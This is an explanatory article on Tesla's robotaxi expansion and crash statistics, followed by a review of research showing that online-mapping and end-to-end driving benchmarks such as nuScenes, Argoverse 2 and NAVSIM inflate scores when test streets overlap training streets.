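Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet of Model Ys and a safety monitor in each car. It has since removed the monitors from many of the cars. The service expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and later to Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Fort Worth and San Antonio followed in November, bringing the number of cities with driverless service to eight. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person still sits at the wheel, as California requires.

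The fleet grew quickly in the second half of the year. City officials counted about 50 Tesla robotaxis in Austin in June, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered in Texas for driverless operation by November, but cautions that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. More than half of the registered vehicles were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals.

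The service has boundaries, but Tesla does not always publish them. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla arrive à San Antonio, huitième ville du service* (2026) points out that Tesla gave neither a service map nor the number of cars when it announced the San Antonio launch. In June Tesla announced driverless service in the "entire Austin Metro area", but in December it was extending coverage to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, so the earlier area was evidently smaller than the phrase suggests. Without published boundaries, outsiders can't tell which streets Tesla left out or why.

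Elluswamy told investors in October that there was "no fundamental reason" to limit the Cybercab to Austin. Tesla opened two cities in eight days, which would be hard if each needed many months of preparation, so the pace of expansion gives him some support. But Tesla may have done the preparation earlier. Customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, mostly in North America, so the company had ample opportunity to record streets in Dallas or Miami before any robotaxi arrived. The openings are also weak evidence of how well the cars drive, since they show only that Tesla was prepared to operate there.

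### Crash data from the newer cities

In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report with driverless mileage by city. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports a total of about 3.1 million miles from January 22 to October 18. Tesla counted no injuries or airbag deployments, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

The total looks encouraging, but more than two-thirds of the miles come from Austin. The table divides Tesla's estimate among the cities in proportion to their mileage, assuming the same human crash rate everywhere. If human drivers would average x injury crashes, the chance that they would have none is e^(−x).

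| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2,118,015 | 6.2 | 0.2% |
| Dallas | 608,130 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Houston | 225,964 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Orlando | 61,053 | 0.2 | 84% |
| Tampa | 53,117 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Miami | 46,262 | 0.1 | 87% |

If Tesla's counts and its estimate for human drivers are right, the Austin figure is good evidence that the cars are in fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would be. In the three Florida cities combined, human drivers would have had a 63% chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash, so the absence of injuries there is compatible with cars that are much safer than people, about as safe, or somewhat less safe.

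Tesla has since announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, without a breakdown by city. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether the total includes miles with a safety monitor.

Independent evidence is thinner, and most of it is about Austin. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) uses the crash reports Tesla must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The reports list 14 crashes between the launch and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Most of this data predates the period covered by Tesla's safety report. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human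 drivers, data shows*, points out that the cars still had safety monitors in 2025.

Human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, a far lower rate, but Tesla's reports also include minor collisions that the police would never hear about. EVXL puts the human average at about one crash every 200,000 miles once such collisions are included, which would still make Tesla's rate about 3.5 times as high. Tesla also redacted much of the detail in its reports, so outsiders often can't tell what the software did wrong or whether an unfamiliar street contributed.

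NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, though none of those incidents involved a collision or an injury. There does not appear to be any independent comparison of the same software in Austin and in a city new to the service, so the public record is not enough to determine whether Tesla's cars drive worse where the company has had less time to prepare.

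## Map-prediction benchmarks that tested on streets seen in training

Outsiders can't compare how Tesla's software performs on streets it has learned and streets it hasn't, but researchers can make this comparison with models trained on public recordings. The clearest results come from online mapping, in which a model predicts the nearby road layout from live sensor data. For years, researchers tested these models mostly on two datasets in which many of the test streets also appeared in the training data. When they kept the test streets out of the training data, scores on one of the datasets fell by about half or more.

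### What the models predict and how researchers score them

An online mapping model takes images from cameras around the car and, in some versions, lidar data. It extracts visual features from each image, then converts them into a view from above. This conversion, called lifting, is difficult because a single image doesn't record how far away things are. The model then uses the overhead view to predict a map of the surroundings, usually 60 m long and 30 m wide with the car in the middle. Most recent models draw each item as a line through a series of points and label it as a lane divider, a road boundary or a pedestrian crossing. Researchers train and score the model on roads that already have an HD map, which supplies the correct answers.

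The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. For each predicted line, the scoring program finds the distance to the true line, using the Chamfer distance. This is roughly the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other. The prediction counts as correct if the distance is below a threshold. The program then ranks the predictions by the model's own confidence and calculates the average precision (AP), which is high if most of the predicted lines are correct and the model found most of the true ones. It does this for each of the three kinds of line at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, and averages the nine results:

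mAP = (1/9) × Σ AP(kind of line, threshold)

The result ranges from 0 to 100. If a model draws a kerb 0.7 m too far to the left along its whole length, the kerb counts as wrong at the 0.5 m threshold and correct at the other two. A kerb drawn 1.6 m off counts as wrong at all three.

An mAP of 70 therefore doesn't mean that the model mapped 70% of the road correctly. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) points out that a prediction just outside the distance threshold gets no credit, and that the Chamfer distance ignores the order of the points, so a line with the wrong shape can still count as correct. The loosest threshold, 1.5 m, is also lenient for driving, since it is half the width of the Tokyo lane in the altered-map experiment.

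### How the same streets got into both sets

The two datasets are nuScenes, with 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, with 1,000 drives of about 15 seconds each in six American cities. Both were designed mainly for detecting other road users and predicting their movements. Each drive belongs entirely to a training set, a validation set (for comparing versions of a model during development) or a test set (for the final score).

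Training on some drives and testing on others is a fair way to test object detection, because the traffic is different on every drive, but kerbs and lane markings stay where they are. The recording cars covered only about 5 km² for nuScenes and 17 km² for Argoverse 2, and they drove the same streets repeatedly. A drive in the test set could therefore follow a street that the model had already seen in training, along with its correct map.

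*Localization Is All You Evaluate*, by Adam Lilja and three colleagues, measured geographic overlap as the share of validation or test samples recorded within 5 m of a training sample. On nuScenes, the overlap was 79.4% for the validation set and 85.5% for the test set. On Argoverse 2, it was 45.0% and 41.9%.

Before Lilja and his colleagues, Thomas Roddick and Roberto Cipolla had also noticed the problem. In 2020, while working on predicting overhead maps from images, they divided nuScenes by location instead of by drive, which is called a geographic split. Their split was coarse, following the borders of large neighbourhoods that each looked much the same throughout, and it had no separate validation set. Most later work on online mapping kept using the original split.

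In *StreamMapNet*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted all the ground within 30 m of the car and found that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes was also in the training area, compared with 54% in Argoverse 2. They warned that a model that had only memorised these places would fail completely in a new one. They adopted Roddick and Cipolla's split for nuScenes, which reduced the shared area to 11%, and made a new split for Argoverse 2 with no shared area. On nuScenes, this change lowered their own model's score from 62.9 to 33.9 and that of MapTR, an earlier model, from 48.7 to 20.9.

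Yuan and colleagues did not set aside a test set, reasoning that all the maps were public and nobody could hide the answers. Lilja and colleagues disagreed. Without a test set, developers choose their settings on the same streets that produce the final score, so the score will be somewhat too high even if no training drive went near those streets.

### The near and far splits

Lilja and colleagues made two kinds of geographic split for each dataset. In the near split, the training and test streets are in the same cities but in different places. They drew the borders by hand so that each set had a mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. On nuScenes, they also checked that each set had similar shares of rain and night driving. If a nuScenes drive crossed a border, they cut it in two. About 1% of the nuScenes validation and test samples were still within 5 m of a training sample,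 but no Argoverse 2 samples were.

A model predicts the road up to 30 m ahead and behind, so samples on either side of a border can still share some road. To test whether this overlap affected scores, the researchers removed every nuScenes validation and test sample within 60 m of a training sample. The scores of MapTRv2, one of the strongest models at the time, changed by at most 0.4 points.

The far split is meant to test models in cities they haven't seen, and its three Argoverse 2 versions do this. One trains on Miami and Pittsburgh and tests on the other four cities, while the other two hold out Pittsburgh or Miami. Both nuScenes versions train on Boston and at least one district of Singapore, then test on other districts of Singapore, so they don't test models in an unseen city.

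The researchers retrained and retested each model on every split. The table gives test-set mAP for the original and near splits, and the average over the two or three versions of the far split.

| Model | nuScenes: original | near | far | Argoverse 2: original | near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
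| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

MapTRv2's score fell by 46.5 points on nuScenes and 10.1 on Argoverse 2 when the test streets weren't in its training data, and by another 5 to 10 points on the far split. Adding lidar didn't help, as a version with both cameras and lidar fell from 65.8 to 20.1 on nuScenes.

Argoverse 2's smaller overlap probably explains part of its smaller fall in scores. But the models also scored about twice as high on new streets in Argoverse 2 as on new streets in nuScenes, which the overlap can't explain. Yuan and colleagues credit Argoverse 2's greater variety of locations and its cameras, which have a higher resolution and sit higher on the car. Lilja and colleagues conclude that nuScenes is too small to train models for this task.

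### How much of the fall is due to memory

The fall of 46.5 points reflects more than location memorisation, because the near split changes the training streets as well as the test streets, and the new test streets may be harder. The size of the gap depends on which streets are chosen. On the validation sets, the same model's score fell by only 34.8 points, from 61.5 to 26.7.

A comparison within one trained model avoids part of this problem. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) presents a model that uses aerial photographs and the car's cameras. On the original nuScenes split, the model scored 84.4 overall but 54.0 on the samples outside the area covered in training. When trained and tested on separate streets, it scored 54.7. So about 30 points depended on whether the training data covered the place, although the few samples outside the training area could also be harder than average.

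Two further results from *Localization Is All You Evaluate* make it hard to doubt that models were recalling particular streets. The first is from a nuScenes scene where a side road branched off to the left, out of view of every camera. MapTR, trained on the original split, drew the road's edge correctly anyway. It also drew the lane divider on the opposite carriageway, which was hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses only images from a single moment, so it couldn't have picked up these features from images taken a few seconds earlier. When trained on the near split, it drew neither.

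A model may predict a line it cannot see without having memorised it. The researchers point to an Argoverse 2 scene in which a model might have inferred an invisible divider from the width of the road and the mapmakers' habits. That explanation is much less plausible when a model predicts a side road with no visible trace. In another scene, the model trained on streets separate from the test streets drew lane markings next to the car that were visible in the images but missing from the official map. The mAP score counts these as mistakes, so it can penalise correct predictions.

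Lilja and colleagues also tested the effect of more training data. Researchers normally train on nuScenes images taken half a second apart, but the recordings also contain images from in between. Using these gave four times as many samples without adding new streets. Lilja and colleagues then trained MapTRv2 again for about the same number of steps.

| nuScenes split | Set | Usual sampling | Four times denser | Gain |
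|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Validation | 61.5 | 86.4 | 24.9 |
| Original | Test | 72.7 | 87.5 | 14.8 |
| Near | Validation | 26.7 | 27.2 | 0.5 |
| Near | Test | 26.2 | 26.9 | 0.7 |

At 36 km/h, a car travels 5 m in half a second, so the extra images reduce the distance between training samples from 5 m to 1.25 m. This helps a great deal if the model is relying on memorized streets, because there is almost always a training image from nearly the same spot. It is of little use when the model has to map an unfamiliar street, since the extra images only show other streets from slightly different positions.

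In a separate experiment, the researchers added the near split's validation samples, which showed new streets, to the training set, making it about a fifth larger. MapTRv2's score on the test streets rose from 26.2 to 28.7, more than three times the gain from quadrupling the number of images of the original training streets.

On Argoverse 2, denser sampling improved the scores on both splits by 2.6 to 4.7 points. The contrast between the splits therefore appears only on nuScenes, which had the most overlap between training and test streets.

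### Remembered places and familiar shapes

A model can also do badly on a new street because the road has an unusual shape, even if the model never relied on memorized locations. Hubbertz and colleagues try to separate these two causes. For each validation sample, they measure the distance to the nearest training sample and how closely its true map resembles the most similar training map. On the original nuScenes split, the two measures are strongly correlated (r = 0.72), so samples far from the training data also tend to have less familiar layouts. Comparing near and far samples without accounting for layout would therefore confuse the two effects.

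To isolate memory of the place, the researchers select a group of samples close to the training data and a group far from it, matched so that the road shapes in both are equally familiar. They measure the error of each predicted line with the Fréchet distance, which does take the order of the points into account, and compare the median errors M of the two groups:

localisation overfitting = (M_far − M_close) / M_close

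If the median error were 0.6 m near training streets and 0.9 m away from them, the result would be 0.5, meaning the error is 50% larger away from those streets. A model that doesn't rely on memorized places would score about zero.

To measure the effect of road shape, Hubbertz and colleagues took only samples far from any training street, sorted them by how unusual their layout was, and measured how quickly the error grew as layouts became more unusual. Road shape also matters when collecting training data, because a thousand more recordings of straight four-lane roads would add new places but few new shapes. They found that removing such near-duplicates from the training data improved performance, even though it made the training set smaller.

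### Rankings and design choices

The models lost different numbers of points, which could have made the old split unreliable for choosing between them, but the order of those that Lilja and colleagues tested stayed largely the same. Among the four models in the table, VectorMapNet came last and MapTR second to last on nearly every split, while MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet were close enough to change places.

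Smaller design decisions carried over less well. MapTR compared several lifting methods and found that one called GKT worked best. GKT did beat an alternative called BEVFormer on the original nuScenes validation set, by 48.8 to 47.8, but it lost on the near split, by 19.0 to 20.6. MapTRv2 found that training the model to estimate depth as a side task raised its score by 3.2 points. On the near split, the gain was 0.6 points on nuScenes and zero on Argoverse 2.

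Differences this small may be due to chance. When the researchers varied MapTRv2's learning rate and another training setting on the near split, its score ranged from 26.5 to 27.2, a wider spread than the apparent gain from depth. The results suggest that the old benchmark made some design choices look more important than they are on new streets, but they don't show that BEVFormer is better than GKT.

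Results from later models suggest that the rankings are less reliable too. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retrained several earlier models on the near split. The table compares the retrained models' scores with the scores on the original split, all on validation streets.

| Model | nuScenes: original | near | Argoverse 2: original | near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
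| DAMap | 62.8 | 25.5 | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

MapTracker led MapTRv2 by almost 15 points on the original nuScenes split but by less than one point on new streets. DAMap was slightly better than MapTRv2 on the original splits of both datasets and worse on both near splits. The original split could also understate differences, since MapLightning's lead over MapTracker on nuScenes was 1.6 points on that split and 7.8 on new streets.

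Zheng and colleagues were comparing rival models with their own, and the rivals' developers might have tuned those models to score higher on the near split. But Zheng and colleagues used the official code for the models they retrained, and less careful tuning alone seems unlikely to remove a 15-point lead.

### Which split researchers use now

There is still no single standard split. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most methods still used the original nuScenes split, despite the known overlap between training and test streets. *DAMap* (2025), for example, uses it. *PredMapNet* (2026) reports results on separate streets but tests its individual components on the old split. In those tests, adding depth estimation as a side task raised the score from 76.3 to 76.9. This kind of addition had almost no effect on MapTRv2 when the test streets were new.

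Other recent work has moved to geographic splits, though not to the same one. *D2HDMap* (2026) uses the split from *StreamMapNet*, while Zheng and colleagues use the near split by default. They also tested MapLightning on the others:

| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| From *StreamMapNet* | 45.8 | 74.1 |
| Near | 35.3 | 63.3 |

Both geographic splits of Argoverse 2 keep the training and validation streets apart, yet scores are almost 11 points lower on the near split. Overlap can't explain the gap, so the near split probably has harder validation streets or less useful training streets. A score on "separate streets" therefore means little unless the developers name the split.

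MapLightning's 35.3 and 63.3 appear to be the best near-split scores so far for a model that uses only the car's cameras. They may be slightly too high, because Zheng and colleagues compared different numbers of layers and past images and reported the best combination's score for nuScenes. The near split has a test set to avoid this problem, but they give no results on it.

Models that use aerial or satellite images score higher. AerialFusionMapNet's 54.7 on separate nuScenes streets is well above 35.3, but an aerial photograph of a new street already shows much of its layout. Such a model needs an up-to-date image and an accurate position as well as the car's sensors. *ReSMap* (2026), which uses satellite images, reports 84.9 on the original nuScenes split only for comparison with earlier work, and warns that the overlap may inflate the result. As long as papers report such figures, a reader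 who overlooks the split label could take 84.9 and 35.3 for results of the same test.

*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes, a dataset that keeps training and validation drives at least 40 m apart and test drives at least 50 m from both. Its creators don't publish the maps of the test streets, so developers can't train on them or tune their models to them. This answers Yuan and colleagues' objection that a test set is pointless when the maps are public. The paper describes it as the first test set of this kind for online mapping. Many researchers also use nuScenes to test end-to-end driving models, so its overlap may affect planning scores too.

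### Models that start from an outdated map

A car often has a map that is mostly right but a few years old. A model could start from this map and use the car's sensors to correct it. Because real changes to roads are rare, developers train such models on correct maps with artificial errors added. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024), Bateman, Xu and colleagues at Nuro, a self-driving company, tested whether this training prepares a model for real changes. They gave their models Nuro's map from 2020 and had them predict roads that the company's cars had recorded in the second half of 2023.

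They included only changes large enough that Nuro had sent cars to survey the area again. This gave them 1,240 scenes of 30 seconds each, with the 2023 map as the correct answer. For comparison, they took more than 3,300 scenes from areas held out of training and added small artificial errors to a correct map.

The training data came from Houston and Mountain View. To create artificial errors, the engineers tried deleting, duplicating, and mislabeling lines, moving single points or whole lines, and shifting or rotating the entire map as if the car had misjudged its position. The table gives mAP on the same 0 to 100 scale as before.

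| Errors in the training maps | Test on artificial errors | Test on real changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Small errors of many kinds | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| The same, with larger errors in the car's position | 99.4 | 86.5 |
| The same, with 80% of lines deleted | 60.1 | 60.7 |

The model trained on maps without errors learned to copy the map it received and ignore the sensors. It still scored 82.4 when tested on real changes, because most of the lines in any scene had stayed the same since 2020. The other results are therefore best judged by how far they exceed 82.4, the score for copying the map unchanged.

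By that standard, training on artificial errors was poor preparation for real changes. It closed 94% of the gap between the copying model's score and a perfect 100 on the artificial test, but only 19% on real changes. The best setting in the study, which added larger position errors, closed 23% on real changes. These percentages are rough because mAP doesn't count corrected errors directly, but the difference is large.

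Making the artificial errors more severe, by deleting more lines from the training maps, made the model worse on real changes. With 80% of the lines deleted, it did much worse than copying the old map. Bateman and colleagues had reason to expect improvement, because a model might rely more on its sensors if its training maps were often incomplete.

The average also doesn't show which changes the model missed. In the engineers' examples, it correctly redrew a rebuilt driveway and a moved kerb. But where a junction had new medians or there was a new road, it mostly kept the 2020 layout, even though the sensor data showed the changes.

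## Does the NAVSIM benchmark reward remembering places?

A model that has memorised a street can draw a better map of it, but a map is only an intermediate step towards driving. In 2026 two research groups tested whether end-to-end driving models also plan better on streets they saw in training. Both used NAVSIM, a popular benchmark for such models, and their results appear to conflict.

### How NAVSIM scores a planned path

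Researchers had often tested end-to-end models on nuScenes by measuring how far the planned path was from the human driver's. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *NAVSIM* that this was a poor test because about 75% of the situations in nuScenes are simple straight driving, so a model with no cameras could match the best ones by continuing the car's current motion. The measure also penalised safe paths that differed from the human's.

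Dauner and colleagues built NAVSIM from 120 hours of recordings in nuPlan, a public dataset from Motional that covers Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each test scene, the model receives sensor data from one moment and optionally the 1.5 seconds before it. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The model then plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulation can detect collisions, but the model plans only once per scene, so it never has to correct its own errors.

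The result is the Predictive Driver Model score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car's time to collision never falls below a safe margin, and C is 1 if its acceleration is comfortable.

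A safe, smooth plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. If the same plan puts one corner of the car over the edge of the road, it scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all scenes, usually given on a scale of 0 to 100.

To make the test harder, Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car that kept its speed and direction would score more than 80 out of 100. They also removed scenes in which the human driver's path scored less than 80, often because of errors in the data. This left about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for testing. On the test scenes, human drivers scored 94.8, and a simple model that knows only the car's motion and the instruction scored 65.6. The first camera-based models scored about 84. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduced DrivoR, which scored 93.7.

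*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which also tests whether a model can recover from a slightly wrong position. The model first plans from a recorded scene, as in v1. It then plans again from artificial images showing the street from places the car might have reached four seconds later, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. The hardest test set has 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 artificial ones, rendered in advance from three-dimensional reconstructions.

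Artificial scenes close to the end of the model's first plan count most towards the second-stage score. The final score is the product of the two stages, so a model that scores 0.7 in both gets 0.49. This extended score, EPDMS, also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Other vehicles react to the car. The best camera-based model on the public leaderboard in March 2026 scored 54.5. Both versions of NAVSIM were still in use in November, when *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) named them as its benchmarks.

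### Driving from memories of earlier trips

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked how much of a NAVSIM score depends on seeing the current traffic. They used DrivoR, a planner that condenses the images from four cameras into 64 short numerical summaries, proposes a set of paths and picks the one it rates highest. They replaced the camera images with stored summaries from earlier drives in the same place.

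Their memory bank contains summaries of all the training scenes, each with its position and heading. For a test scene, the program finds up to ten memories recorded within 20 m, at most one per drive, and gives them to the planner along with where each was recorded relative to the car. Most of these memories come from several weeks before or after the test drive, so they can show the shape of the road and how busy it usually is, but not where the other cars are now. The researchers retrained the planner for this input, and it still gets the car's current motion and the instruction.

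For comparison, Löwens and colleagues also tested the planner with an HD map instead of memories, and with neither.

| Input besides the car's motion and the instruction | NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| HD map | 86.6 | 40.8 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 |
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 46.7 |

Memories closed 88% of the gap between driving blind and driving with cameras on v1, and 91% on v2. With a single memory, the planner scored 89.8 on v1. The HD map closed about two-thirds of the gap on both versions. Löwens and colleagues suggest that memories did better because they also carry information that isn't in the map, such as typical crowding. But some of the difference may be because the map version needed a new encoder to turn map data into a form the planner could use, while the memories came from DrivoR's own camera encoder.

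A car can do so well without seeing the traffic partly because the test lasts only four seconds and the model is given the car's motion at the start. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the model can combine that braking with the memorized location of a crossing ahead and continue to slow down. The planner also drove more cautiously without cameras, so its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0 while its collision score hardly changed.

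Using memories instead of cameras worked much less well in closed-loop tests. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes that start from a standstill, the driving score was 61.0 with cameras and 34.7 with memories. On RealEngine, a simulator based on real scenes, the researchers ran 21 safety tests with extra road users inserted. The planner scored 53.8 with cameras and 28.1 with memories, which was lower than the 39.2 it scored with neither.

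These results show that knowing the place and the car's initial motion is nearly enough for a high NAVSIM score. They don't show that ordinary models memorise places, because the researchers supplied the memories during the test. Adding memories to DrivoR's camera images left its v1 score at 93.7, so DrivoR already had most of the useful information about the place. It could have got this information from the images or from learning the streets in training.

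### DrivoR without Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues retrained the ordinary camera-based DrivoR without any scenes from Pittsburgh, then tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM v2. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, when it should have fallen if the model had relied on remembering those streets.

Löwens and colleagues also removed two of Bench2Drive's simulated towns from the training data. The driving score in those towns was 61.0 before the removal and 61.2 after, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from 24.1% to 27.7%, a difference of about two routes. They conclude that, for the DrivoR models they tested, memorising geography is "an unlikely primary explanation" of the scores.

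The Bench2Drive result is less informative than it looks, because a model trained on the standard version of the training data had less opportunity to memorise the test streets than a model trained on NAVSIM. The standard version had fewer repeat visits to the same places, so the researchers had to use a version with ten times as many drives for their memory experiment. The Pittsburgh result doesn't have this weakness, but Löwens and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

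### A comparison on 7,941 unseen scenes

Three months later, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) reported in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM v1 were within 4 m of a training scene, slightly more overlap than other researchers had found in nuScenes. Poh and colleagues created a geographic split with all four cities in each set, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

They trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, and Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. Both also learn to predict an overhead map as a side task. DrivoR uses cameras and has no map task. The fourth model, Ego-MLP, takes only the car's own motion as input, so it can't recognise a place.

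Poh and colleagues compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original split's training data often included the same street from another drive, whereas the geographic split's did not. Testing each version on its own test set would have been misleading, because the two sets contain different streets. On those sets, DiffusionDrive scored only 2.1 points lower on the geographic split, LTF scored 0.3 lower and Ego-MLP scored 2.3 higher, which suggests that the new test scenes were easier.

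| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP's drop of 1.5 points can't be due to remembering streets. It probably reflects differences between the training sets. For example, the geographic one has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. These differences could also have hurt the other three models, perhaps by more than 1.5 points, so the table alone doesn't show how much of their drop comes from memory.

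### Subtracting the effect of the training set

Poh and colleagues divided the 7,941 scenes into two groups to test whether the original split helps because models remember places. In 6,769 scenes, a drive from the original training set had passed within 5 m in roughly the same direction. In the other 1,172, none had. If models remember places, the original split's advantage should appear only in the first group, whereas if the geographic training set is simply worse, models trained on it should do worse in both.

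For DiffusionDrive, the version trained on the original split scored 6.9 points higher in the first group and 0.7 points higher in the second. The 0.7 is an estimate of how much better the original training set was in general, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.5 to 1.9, includes zero. Subtracting it from 6.9 leaves 6.2 points that depend on having trained on data from the test locations.

| Model | Lead where a training drive had passed | Lead where none had | Difference (95% interval) |
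|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 6.9 | 0.7 | 6.2 (4.3 to 8.4) |
| LTF | 5.0 | −2.8 | 7.7 (5.7 to 9.8) |
| DrivoR | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.6 (1.8 to 5.6) |
| Ego-MLP | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 (−1.5 to 3.0) |

This is much stronger evidence of location memorisation than the overall drops. All three models with sensors show the effect, and there is no clear sign of it in the one model that can't recognise a place. The lead is largest within 2 m of a training drive and statistically indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 m.

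The two groups of scenes also have different mixes of cities. Singapore accounts for 63% of the scenes where no training drive had passed, but only 23% of the others, so Poh and colleagues repeated the subtraction within each city. DiffusionDrive's difference was 6.1 points in Singapore, 5.3 in Boston and 13.4 in Pittsburgh, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the overall difference. Las Vegas had too few unvisited scenes for a useful estimate. DrivoR's difference in Boston was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

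LTF's figure of 7.7 is probably too high. In places where no training drive had passed, the version trained on the geographic split did better than the other version, but only because of about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Without those drives, the −2.8 in the table would be −0.2, and LTF's figure would be closer to 5 points.

The original version of DiffusionDrive led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by 6.9 points on new scenes from streets in its training data. Having trained on the place therefore helped almost as much as having trained on the scene itself.

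### Complete failures and small errors

Most of the lost points come from scenes where the plan scored zero. DiffusionDrive's share of zero-scoring scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% when it was trained on the geographic split, and DrivoR's rose from 2.7% to 5.5%. LTF's rose less, from 12.1% to 15.1%, as did Ego-MLP's, from 28.4% to 30.1%. DiffusionDrive's average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points, so the additional zeros account for about four-fifths of its drop.

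NAVSIM gives the same score of 0 for slightly crossing the edge of the drivable area as for driving into a pedestrian. In one scene on a narrow Pittsburgh road, DiffusionDrive and LTF both scored 0.98 when trained on the original split. When trained on the geographic split, both planned a path a few decimetres further left, crossed the edge of the drivable area, and scored 0. About half of DrivoR's score loss came from leaving the road by less than half a metre, which may be enough to hit a kerb. DiffusionDrive's errors were more serious, since almost half of its loss came from leaving the road by more than half a metre, and collisions on the road added another 1.4 points.

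### Road that the cameras could not see

DiffusionDrive and LTF predict a map as well as a path, so Poh and colleagues could also test how accurately they predicted the road. They measured intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true road overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect prediction scores 1. About 65% of the map was outside the camera images or hidden behind something.

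| Model and training split | Visible road | Invisible road |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DiffusionDrive, geographic | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LTF, original | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LTF, geographic | 0.54 | 0.40 |

When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive predicted invisible road almost as accurately as visible road, and invisible lane centre lines slightly more accurately than visible ones. It most likely remembered these places from training, as MapTR probably did when it drew a hidden side road on nuScenes, because both models use sensor data from a single moment and could not have seen the hidden parts earlier in the drive. A model can guess some of the invisible road on unfamiliar streets, but much less accurately, with a score of 0.48.

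To test whether the models memorised streets only because they were trained to draw maps, Poh and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF without the map task, once on each split. DiffusionDrive's gap between the splits hardly changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 points, while LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. LTF didn't necessarily memorise more, because removing the map task made both versions worse, and the geographic one lost more. But the results do show that removing the map task doesn't eliminate the gap. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also lost points on the geographic split, which supports this conclusion.

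### SparseDrive on nuScenes

Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that predicts a map before planning a path, on the original nuScenes split and on the geographic near split from *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 on the original split to 22.3 on the near split, a drop similar to that of models built only for mapping. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

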